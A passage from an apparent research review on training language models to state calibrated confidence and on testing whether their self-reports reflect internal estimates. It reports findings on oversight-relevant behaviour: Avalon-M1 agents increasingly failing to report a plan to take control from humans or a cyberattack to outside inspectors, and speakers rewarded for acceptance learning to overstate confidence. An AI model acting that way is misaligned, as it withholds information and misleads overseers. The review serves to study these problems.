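The combination did best on every measure, and CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination for four other reinforcement learning methods. CalibSFT alone worsened discrimination on tasks outside mathematics, so the reward contributed something that the supervised examples did not.

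Damani and colleagues had tried a smaller version of this idea, using 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model. This raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT caused no such drop, perhaps because its examples come from the model being trained.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

RLCR gives the whole response a single reward, so the confidence the model states affects how its answer is trained. For a stated confidence q, the reward is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The difference is 2q, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence, 0.6 at 30% and zero at 0%. This weakens the incentive to be right where the model is least confident, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect if every answer in the group has the same stated confidence.

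Ma and colleagues separate the two rewards in a method called DCPO. It computes one advantage for the reasoning and answer, based on correctness, and another for the confidence tokens, based on how close the stated confidence is to a target. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258.

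It is less clear that RLCR itself reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, was 40.0% with ordinary GRPO and 32.8% with RLCR. The difference across all five benchmarks was about one point. Fan and colleagues found a loss of two to three points on mathematics and code, while Wang, Luo and colleagues found a gain of about one point.

DCPO's confidence reward also has a theoretical weakness. It uses the absolute error between the reported confidence and a target that, much as in CalibSFT, mixes the whole group's accuracy with the result of the individual answer. Ma and colleagues prove that the best report is calibrated under a strictly proper scoring rule, but the absolute error is not one. Suppose the target weights both parts equally and the model is right 30% of the time on a question. The target is then about 65% after right answers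 and 15% after wrong ones. The best report would be the average, 30%, under the squared error, but under the absolute error it is the more common target, 15%. If the model is right 90% of the time, the best report under the absolute error is 95%. DCPO therefore favors numbers that are somewhat too extreme, though giving more weight to the group's accuracy reduces the problem.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, DCPO had a slightly lower calibration error than RLCR on mathematics. When Fan and colleagues compared the two, DCPO's error was higher (0.22 against 0.16), so the ranking depends on the details of training.

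### Reading the confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues argue that sampling the number as text causes problems that changing the reward doesn't fix. If the true probability is 60%, a model that answers "90%" or "30%" with equal chance is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.09 higher than if it always answered "60%". Training therefore favors one fixed number for each situation. The models they tested used only a few numbers overall, so right and wrong answers often shared the same one.

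Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and analyzed its uncertainty, the confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the total probability of the two:

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

Here z_H and z_L are the model's scores for the two tokens, and σ is the logistic function, which turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because c is a smooth function of the weights, training can reduce its squared error by gradient descent without first sampling a better number.

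The gradient on the difference between the scores still contains the factor c(1 − c), so learning slows when c is near 0 or 1. If c is stuck at 0.98 in the toy model's low state, the gradient is only about 0.027, but every answer contributes to it, whereas a model that samples its numbers has to produce "30%" by chance before it can learn that 30% is better. Also, c can take any value between 0 and 1, even one the model has never output.

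Fan and colleagues also varied where the confidence came from and how they trained it. The results below are for mathematics, with one training run of Qwen3-8B per method.

| Source of the confidence | Training of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled number | None (correctness reward only) | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Sampled number | Reward (RLCR) | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Two tokens | Reward | 0.26 | 0.87 |
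| Average over the digit probabilities | Direct regression | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Two tokens | Direct regression (CREDO) | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Separate output head | Predicting correctness | 0.11 | 0.90 |

CREDO needed both the direct regression and the two tokens. It was also the most accurate method in these runs, at 75.3% compared with 71.7% for the correctness reward alone. Part of that gain came from another feature, which gives more weight to answers whose results differ most from the model's confidence.

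The separate output head is the most relevant comparison for the argument about outcome rewards. The researchers trained the model on correctness alone and added a small predictor of whether each answer was right. The predictor's estimates were almost as good as CREDO's and much better than the numbers the same kind of model stated. So a model trained only to be correct can have the information needed for a good estimate and still not state one.

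The probabilities the model gives to different numbers contain some of that information. Averaging over its digit probabilities, instead of sampling a single number, raised the correctness-trained model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 across three runs, without retraining.

CREDO's main advantage for users is that they can set the minimum confidence for accepting an answer more finely, with 372 possible cut-offs on mathematics compared with 15 for RLCR. Of the half of answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. But the user needs access to the token probabilities, so CREDO's confidence is closer to the output of a built-in probe than to a stated estimate.

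### Rewarding agreement with the model's own behavior

The rewards so far compare the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) compare it mainly with how consistently the model gives the same answer. If a model names the same wrong city in 95 of 100 attempts, a faithful report in this sense is "95%", while a report calibrated to the facts is close to "0%". The full reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration, partly because faithfulness and calibration can conflict.

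Their method, RLMF, adds a second level of self-assessment. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its response, and the researchers calculate the share F of sentences whose confidence is close enough to the model's consistency. They then ask the model to predict this share. If its prediction is F′, the accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

When a response is more faithful than the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of the response's advantage by 1 + Z. For example, if the response's faithfulness F is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.5, Z is 0.91, so this part is multiplied by 1.91. Less faithful responses don't get this adjustment. Training therefore favors faithful responses, especially those whose faithfulness the model predicted accurately.

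Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy, and that the models became better at predicting their own performance. The training target, consistency, is closer to a fact about the model itself than correctness is. But consistency is a property of the model's behavior over many samples, so a report that matches it doesn't show that the model is reading an internal estimate.

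### How GRPO can turn a good reward into overconfidence

The training algorithm can also distort a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events, with the logarithmic score as the reward. In their simplest experiment, each question belonged to one of 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest available number for categories below 50% and to the highest for those above, giving a calibration error of 0.24. The error was under 0.01 with PPO, or with GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation.

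An example with the Brier score shows the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the model's predictions in a group are "70%" and half are "90%". All of them are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "90%" | Advantage of "90%" | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
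| Doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

The reward correctly favors "70%" over "90%", because "90%" gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. Training then favors "90%", the more extreme number, because the event happens more often than not.

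The same thing happened when Bereket and Leskovec trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the alternatives.

When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the effect should be weaker, because a group usually contains both right and wrong answers. But the effect could return on questions where the model always gives the same answer, since every report in the group then has the same outcome. If such answers were right 70% of the time across many questions, the division would again push the reports toward 100%. Liu and colleagues leave out the division, while Ma and colleagues keep it.

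### New tasks and other kinds of report

The gains from rewarding stated confidence carry over only partly to new tasks. The table compares each trained model with its starting model on tasks left out of training.

| Method and training task | New task | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, question answering | Six other benchmarks | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Five other benchmarks | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
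| Rewarding Doubt, trivia | Medical exam questions | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, trivia | Commonsense questions | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Rewarding Doubt, one answer per question | Several answers per question | 0.53 → 0.18 | 0.60 → 0.66 |

Discrimination improved in every case. Calibration usually improved too, but was still much worse than on the training task. For the model trained with RLCR on question answering, calibration error was 0.03 on that task and 0.21 on the others. One likely reason is that the model learns to state confidence levels that match its accuracy on the training task. If it learned to say "62%" after every answer, it would be well calibrated on a task where it is right 62% of the time, but off by 22 points on one where it is right 40% of the time.

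The trained models' confidence estimates can also be inconsistent on new tasks. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in different answers to it should total no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's totals were close to 100% on the training task. On other tasks they were often higher, though still closer to 100% than those of the model trained for correctness.

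Still, the reports seem to transfer better than probes. On the commonsense and medical questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' probe had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55, compared with 0.64 and 0.66 for the trained reports. Leaving out the written analysis of uncertainty raised RLCR's error on new tasks from 0.21 to 0.26, while the correctness-trained model's error was 0.46, so the analysis explains only a little of RLCR's transfer. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model's reports may also draw on the representations it uses to solve the problem.

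In all of these tests, the model gives the same kind of report that earned the reward, a number attached to an answer. The tests don't show whether it would also hedge appropriately in ordinary conversation or estimate well its chance of finishing a long task. Liu and colleagues train the numbers with RLMF, then have another language model rewrite the response with a suitable phrase for each number, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain", so they don't rely on training with numbers to teach the model to hedge in words.

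## Training in which someone acts on the report

Reinforcement learning can train a model to report accurately even if no one grades the report. If a person or another program acts on the report, and the reward depends on how that action turns out, a misleading report lowers the reward. The zero-gradient proof doesn't cover this case, because the action comes after the report and can change the reward.

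### A listener who can pay for a sure answer

Suppose the two-state toy model gives a listener its answer with the report "90%" or "30%". The listener can't check the answer, but can either accept it or replace it with one that is certain to be right. The model and the listener get the same reward, which is 1 for a correct result, minus 0.2 if the listener replaces the answer. The expected reward for accepting is 0.9 in the high state and 0.3 in the low state, while the reward for replacing is 0.8 in both. A listener who believes the report accepts the answer after "90%" and replaces it after "30%".

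| Report | Return in the high state | Return in the low state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the state | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Always "30%" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Always "90%" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Swapped | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Without a report, the listener would do best to pay the fee every time and earn 0.80. An accurate report raises the average return by 0.05 because the listener can skip the fee when the answer is probably right.

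Let π be the probability that the model says "90%", and p its chance of being right. Let a and b be the probabilities that the listener accepts after "90%" and after "30%". Saying "90%" earns ap + 0.8(1 − a) on average, and saying "30%" earns bp + 0.8(1 − b). By the softmax formula, the gradient on "90%" is

π(1 − π)(a − b)(p − 0.8)

Starting from even odds, with a listener who takes the words literally, the push is +0.025 in the high state and −0.125 in the low state. It is stronger in the low state because accepting a weak answer loses 0.5, while paying unnecessarily loses only 0.1.

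The factor a − b measures how much the listener responds to the report. If the listener ignores it, the gradient is zero again. This can happen when the listener is learning too. Suppose the model says "90%" on 80% of high-state questions and 20% of low-state ones. Answers marked "90%" are then right 78% of the time, so the listener still does better by always paying. If it learns to do that before the reports improve, the reports stop receiving a training signal. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes on costless messages (*Lecture 4*, 2024) point out that such games always have a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages carry no information.

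### A speaker rewarded for acceptance

Now suppose the model earns 1 whenever the listener accepts its answer, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. The gradient on "90%" becomes π(1 − π)(a − b), which is +0.25 in both states when starting from even odds, so the model learns to say "90%" every time. A listener who keeps believing it earns 0.6 per question, while one who stops believing it pays every time and earns 0.8. According to Wolitzky, when the sender always wants the same action from the receiver, every equilibrium is uninformative.

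Many real rewards lie between these two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender whose message influences an action that affects both sides. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges its information falls in. Under further assumptions, the receiver learns more in the most informative equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

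The toy example shows a similar effect if the model's chance of success can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Suppose the model earns the joint return plus a bonus whenever the listener accepts. It then recommends acceptance whenever its chance of success is above 0.8 minus the bonus:

- With no bonus, it recommends answers that are more than 80% likely to be right, and the joint return averages 0.82.
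- With a bonus of 0.1, the cut-off falls to 70% and the return to 0.815.
- With a bonus of 0.2, the cut-off is 60%. The recommended answers are right 80% of the time on average, so the listener gains nothing by following the advice.

If the bonus is any larger, the listener should ignore the model. A chatbot trained partly on whether users accept its answers gets this kind of bonus.

### Any consistent code will do

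Even a fully shared reward trains the model to make only the distinctions the listener uses. The listener in the example has one decision to make, so two messages are enough. If the model said "81%" in the high state and "79%" in the low state, a listener with a cut-off at 80% would make the right choice every time and earn the full 0.85. But the model's Brier score would be 0.27, worse than the 0.24 it would get by always saying "60%".

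The words could even swap meanings. If the listener happens to accept after "30%" and pay after "90%", a − b is negative and the gradient trains the model to say "30%" when it is probably right. The model and listener would do just as well as with the usual meanings, but the reports would mislead anyone else who read them.

The reward can train the exact number if the listener faces many different decisions. Suppose the price of a sure answer varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the model doesn't know it when it reports q. A listener who believes the report accepts when q exceeds 1 minus the price. This happens with probability q, so accepted answers contribute pq to the average return, and paying contributes (1 − q²)/2. The total is

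½ + ½[p² − (q − p)²]

The part in square brackets is the average reward in RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method, which scores the stated number directly. A listener with unpredictable costs therefore has the same effect as a Brier score, although nobody grades the report. This holds only if the listener takes the number literally.

A listener who has learned the model's habits doesn't need it to report its estimates literally. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a speaker who exaggerates its confidence and leans toward the previous speaker's number. It proves that a listener trained on past conversations can recover the true probability from both speakers' numbers, as long as the distortion is reversible. The joint reward then no longer favors an undistorted report.

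They also show that two levels are too few when the listener has to combine the report with other evidence. In one theoretical task, two agents hold alternate pieces of evidence and take turns to speak. If they exchange exact probabilities, each turn adds one piece of evidence, and the last speaker's probability reflects all of it. If they name only the action they prefer, every message can end up repeating the first one. In a three-turn example of this, a quarter of the time the final decision differs from the one the full evidence supports.

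Shi and colleagues gave two copies of a language model, without further training, different halves of a maze map and let them exchange messages over four rounds. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. Recalibrating the probabilities before passing them on at least doubled the success rate for all four. For GPT-5.4-nano, much of the gain came from accounting for the fact that the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Because the recalibration didn't change the weights of the model stating the probabilities, the experiment shows that better probabilities help a partner, but not that training with a joint reward would produce them.

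How a listener asks for confidence also affects which answers pass its fixed cut-off. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), rewording the request moved the reported confidence for 4–9% of the same answers across a cut-off of 80%.

### Training with a listener who reads ordinary English

One way to preserve the ordinary meaning of words is to use a listener who already understands them and doesn't change during training. Two projects from 2024 did this.

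Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a model answer each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, in its own words. A second model decided whether to accept each response. It saw the text with the answer removed, so it had to judge by how confident the response sounded. The researchers then built preference pairs for DPO, ranking accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally high, rejected right answers lower, and accepted wrong answers lowest.

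The table shows the AUROC of the listener's acceptance.

| Speaker | Before training | DPO on correctness alone | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain came from taking the listener into account. The effect carried over to people. Annotators who didn't know the answers accepted 32 of Mistral-7B's wrong answers before LACIE and 17 after it, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed (31 before and 30 after). The test was small, with five annotators and fewer than 80 usable responses from each model.

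LACIE's ranking isn't quite a joint reward, because it ranks a hesitant wrong answer as high as a confident right one. A model could satisfy it by being wrong and sounding unsure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same on the questions the models answered, but Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%. The model also learned to signal confidence through its tone. For example, it gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." when it correctly answered a question about the month of the attack.

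*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to whole paragraphs. Llama 2 7B wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. This is a proper scoring rule, but it scores the reader's forecast, so the model could use any wording that led the reader to the right probabilities.

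The researchers first gave Llama some ability to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model summarize them, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reader during this stage was a pair of smaller models trained to imitate how a large language model reads such text, and a penalty kept Llama close to its starting point. Both measures discouraged Llama from writing in a code that only the reader could understand.

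Readers of the trained model's paragraphs, both human and simulated, made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of a version trained with reinforcement learning only for correctness. Their accuracy was similar or better. The improvement extended to science questions and biographies, which the training had not included. Reinforcement learning also improved on the fine-tuned model, so the gains did not come from the summaries alone.

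### Rewards for a team's result

LACIE and linguistic calibration both compare the listener's response with the correct answer. The purest test would reward only what the team achieves.

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used teams of three copies of Gemma 2 9B with the same weights. One copy received a question and sent queries to the other two, the helpers. One helper could search Wikipedia and the other could search medical abstracts. Each helper marked its reply as either an answer or a hedge, and the first copy then gave a final answer. The team's shared reward was the accuracy of that answer minus a small penalty for each search. The reward did not score the marks directly.

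Each round of training sampled 32 attempts at each question, found the sequence of actions with the best average reward, and fine-tuned the model on the best attempt that followed it. Averaging first made the model less likely to learn from a lucky guess. After three rounds, the researchers tested the model alone, without search. Its tendency to choose "answer" over "hedge" separated questions it got right from those it got wrong much better than before training. It did nearly as well as a model trained directly to answer when right and hedge when wrong. The helpers also learned when to search. The medical helper went from searching on 98% of medical questions to searching on 23%, with almost the same accuracy.

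In a variant of the experiment, the researchers told the asker which helper had sent each reply, so that it could learn to trust the medical helper on medical questions and ignore the marks. The marks became much less informative even though the reward was the same, which suggests that the listener's reliance on them had made them informative. The factor a − b predicts this result, because the incentive to make a report accurate weakens as the listener relies on it less.

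The marks probably kept their ordinary meaning because the asker acted on that meaning from the start. Before any training, it passed on the answer 80% of the time when it received one answer and one hedge.

Eisenstein and colleagues also work out when such a team should learn informative marks. In their model, each helper either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. Suppose one helper's search finds the right answer 80% of the time and the other's 30%, while a guess is right 25% of the time and searching carries a penalty of 0.05. The only stable outcome in pure strategies is that the helper with the better search uses it and the other hedges. If the second helper's search were right 75% of the time, there would be two such outcomes, one of which would have the helper with the slightly worse search answering confidently. Because they assume that confidence goes with searching,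 their analysis doesn't explain why the marks also became informative about what the language model knew without searching.

Later work has measured how much a team can depend on such reports. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MASCAL, in which one agent passes its answer and a probability to a second agent. The probability comes from two reserved tokens, as in CREDO. After training, the researchers hid the probability or replaced it with a random number:

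| What the second agent receives | Accuracy, questions needing several searches | Accuracy, reviewing mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's probability | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| No probability | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| A random number | 49.3% | 73.1% |

Part of the drop may have occurred because the second agent never trained without the first agent's reported probability. Still, the team's result clearly depended on that report, so a shared reward could in principle have trained the first agent's reporting. MASCAL doesn't test this, because it scores the first agent's probability directly and freezes that agent before training the second.

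*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) does use a shared reward to train a much larger system, a 120-billion-parameter model that works as an organization of up to nine agents with the same weights. Every token that any agent writes, including messages to teammates, gets the same advantage. During training, the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reviews became more accurate. Because thousands of actions share one advantage, the effect of a single misleading message is hard to detect. Agents could also read everything a teammate had written, so they depended less on its summary of how the work was going.

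Agents could not earn a reward in training for reporting to people outside the organization, and such reports became rarer. In one test, agents could tell an independent inspector about a plan to take control from a human committee. They did so in every run early in training, but in at most 7% of runs later. In a test involving a cyberattack, outside reporting fell from 77% of runs to 0%. In a third test, involving an unsafe product, it fell and then mostly recovered. The agents almost never took part in the wrongdoing. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the lack of a reward for outside reports may explain the decline, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

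No published study appears to have measured the gradient toward accurate reports in any of these settings. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that a team's reward can select for informative reports, but they fine-tuned on the best attempts instead of using a policy gradient, and the reports had only two levels.

### Notes for a later run

Sometimes a later run of the same model acts on the report. A run that starts from a note has no access to the earlier activations, unlike a model reasoning toward its own answer. If the first run's activations indicate a possible gap in its proof, the later run can get that information only from the note.

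In an earlier example, the toy model could keep its draft or start again. If one run writes the draft and a note about it, and the next run makes that choice, an accurate note raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. But training teaches the first run to write accurate notes only if the note's tokens receive credit for the second run's result. If developers score each run separately, the note can't affect the first run's reward, so the average gradient from the note's tokens is zero.

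Such notes are common in long tasks. In Avalon-M1, when an agent's context grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The agents also share an archive of plans and research notes. If the summary leaves out a doubt, the agent may lose it, although Avalon-M1 keeps the full record and agents can search for it.

Agents don't always write for others unprompted. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked for days on improving language models. In the first 15.8 hours, they read one another's files 37 times but left no notes for their teammates. The operator then told them that the team's submission would count in the final result, and they began sharing their findings without further prompting. Because an instruction caused this change, the change isn't evidence about what a reward would teach.

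Because the same weights write and read the note, training could gradually change what its words mean for both writing and reading. "Probably fine" could come to mean "check this again" without any loss of reward. To test for this, researchers could train a model on pairs of runs, with and without credit for the second run's result, and have both people and an untouched copy of the starting model read the notes. If only the trained model could identify the weak drafts from the notes, the notes would be informative, but their words would no longer have their ordinary meanings.

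## Whether an accurate report reads the internal estimate

Scoring rules and listeners can train a model to state accurate probabilities. But an accurate probability might not come from the estimate that determines whether the model answers, checks its work or gives up. The model could base the number on surface signs of difficulty, such as the length of the question, or on a second estimate it learned only for reporting.

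*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a self-report *faithful* if it matches how the model behaves, and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes.

A scoring rule can even train a model to report a number other than its internal estimate. Suppose a model acts as if it had a 90% chance of success on geometry problems, so it never checks its work, but it is right only 60% of the time. Under the Brier score, reporting 90% adds 0.09 to the expected penalty compared with reporting 60%. The reward therefore favors "60%", while the estimate behind the model's actions can stay at 90%. Someone who heard "60%" might wrongly expect the model to check its work.

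### Two models with the same calibration curve

Suppose that short questions always put the two-state toy model in the high state and long ones in the low state. Two copies of the model, A and B, answer in the high state and abstain in the low one. Both also report the probability that their best answer is right, even when they abstain. Model A's report depends on its state, while Model B's depends on the length of the question. On ordinary questions, both report 90% for short questions and 30% for long ones, so they have the same calibration curve, AUROC and Brier score.

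Now suppose researchers change the state directly, without changing the model's ability to find the answer.

| Question | State | Action | Best answer is right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | High | Answers | 90% | "90%" | "90%" |
| Long | Low | Abstains | 30% | "30%" | "30%" |
| Short | Pushed to low | Abstains | 90% | "30%" | "90%" |
| Long | Pushed to high | Answers | 30% | "90%" | "30%" |

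Model B is still right about its answers after the intervention and Model A is not, but only Model A's report matches what the model does. The difference can also matter without an intervention. On short questions from an unfamiliar field, the state may be low and the answers usually wrong, in which case Model A would say "30%" and Model B would still say "90%".

Atkinson and colleagues produced a real pair of models with a related difference, which were two checkpoints of the same model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters with hidden preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, and never trained it to report those preferences. The model learned to choose according to the preferences long before it could report them accurately. At an early checkpoint, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones,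 but only about 0.25 with the ones it reported. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

To find out what had changed, the researchers trained small adapters for new characters on top of each checkpoint. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only one reported accurately, and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The contributions to the two tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups, while choosing depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the others.

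This suggests that the models that reported inaccurately stored the preferences too late in the network for the reporting mechanism to use them. In another experiment that supports this, Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained later layers too. But the models with little overlap also gave inaccurate reports, so comparing those reports with the models' choices would have detected the problem. The problem is harder to detect in Model B because its reports are accurate, and Atkinson and colleagues didn't test the similarity measure on a model like that.

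### Comparison with an outside predictor

If a report draws on the model's own state, the model should predict itself better than an outsider with the same information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about hypothetical behavior, such as whether the model's answer to a given prompt would be an even number. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was more capable.

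This makes it unlikely that Llama was relying only on its training examples and general knowledge, but it doesn't show that Llama was reading a stored estimate. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict itself by *self-simulation*, which means working out its answer internally and then computing the property it was asked about. A model could likewise report its confidence by judging its answer afresh when someone asks. The new judgment might be accurate and still differ from the estimate that led the model not to check its work.

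Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same computation or less. A person who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever isn't introspecting, because anyone in the room could read it too.

They applied this to sampling temperature, the setting that Comșa and Shanahan had asked Gemini about. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models shown the same sentence.

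A confidence report could fail in the same way if the model based it on the hesitant wording of its own solution. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) excludes such cases with a criterion called *internality*, which requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through text the model has already written.

A tie between a model and an outsider is harder to interpret than a win for the model. In the toy example, an outsider who learned that short questions are easy would predict correctness as well as Model A does, even though Model A reads its state. The comparison can reveal that a report depends on the state only on questions where the state varies and the visible cues don't.

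### Labels that the input gives away

A model can pass some tests that seem to require access to its activations without having that access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) in which a model saw sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then had to label new sentences. Simple classifiers did as well as the model or better using only the input embeddings, which represent the words before the network has processed them in context.

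In a second experiment, the labels described how strongly a model held on to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Gemma 3 27B predicted the correct label out of three for its original belief 48% of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

These controls show that the models could have succeeded without access to their activations, but they don't show that the models did so. When Singh and colleagues also computed labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. This is good evidence that models can't report an arbitrary direction on request. It is weaker evidence that they can't report an estimate of success, because a model may already use that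 estimate to make choices.

The same control would be useful for stated confidence. If a classifier that saw only the question and the answer could predict the model's stated numbers, accurate numbers alone would be no evidence that the model had used its internal estimate.

### Changing the estimate directly

In the toy example, changing the state distinguishes Model A from Model B. With a real model, researchers can't be sure that they have changed only the state. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes how an intervention may make a report correct through a path that doesn't include the state. Adding a vector for "bread" could make a model say that it is thinking about bread just because the vector makes that word more likely. Fine-tuning a model to take risks could also teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking", which it would keep repeating even if it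 stopped taking risks.

Confidence has the same problem. A vector that makes a model abstain less might also make its tone more assertive, which would raise the confidence it states without acting through the estimate. Researchers could test for this by adding the vector, restoring the earlier values of the activations that carry the estimate, and seeing whether the report still changes. If it does, the vector affects the report through something other than the estimate. They can also check whether the same interventions change both the action and the report.

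The post on causal bypassing recommends interventions that are unlikely to produce a correct report unless the model reads its internal state. Its main example is the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers injected concepts into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so it shouldn't directly make the model report one. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, according to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025).

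Singh and colleagues found a weakness in this design too. It had only normal and injected trials, so a model could pass by detecting anything unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials. When the researchers let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

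Other results also suggest that models detect a general disturbance rather than its specific content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models can detect an injection without reliably identifying it, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A strong disturbance leaves a trace even in the untrained networks that Rubin and colleagues probed, so detecting one is little evidence that a model can report a subtle estimate.

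In a test of stated confidence, an intervention might also lower the model's stated confidence simply by making its activations unusual. Researchers should therefore both raise and lower the internal estimate, and compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same size. Unusual activations might explain why stated confidence falls after every intervention, but not why it rises when the estimate is raised.

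A report that moves in the right direction may still track the wrong state. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied models' numerical ratings of their own emotion-like states. Steering a state changed its rating as expected, but the rating was often more closely associated with a probe for a different state. Asking for a rating also changed the states, and the ratings mostly reflected the changed states. For confidence, the relevant estimate is the one the model had when it decided whether to check its answer, so a test should measure that estimate before anyone asks about it.

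Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection in the strong sense, requiring a second-order representation, which represents something about another of the model's states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large would be reliable, but it wouldn't meet this standard. A confidence report can be useful without meeting it. If the stated number depends directly on the estimate that guides the model's actions, the user can learn what the model is acting on, whether or not the model represents the estimate as its own.

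### Training on questions about the model itself

Perez and Long proposed training models to introspect. They mainly wanted to learn whether AI systems have experiences or desires, but no one can check a model's answers to those questions. They suggested training models on many kinds of questions about themselves that have known answers, hoping the models would learn a general way of consulting their internal states and use it on the questions that can't be checked. They also recommended limiting what a model could infer from outside evidence, comparing its answers across contexts and with those of similar models, and using interpretability to look for internal states that cause the reports. They warned that the training might change the states it was meant to reveal.

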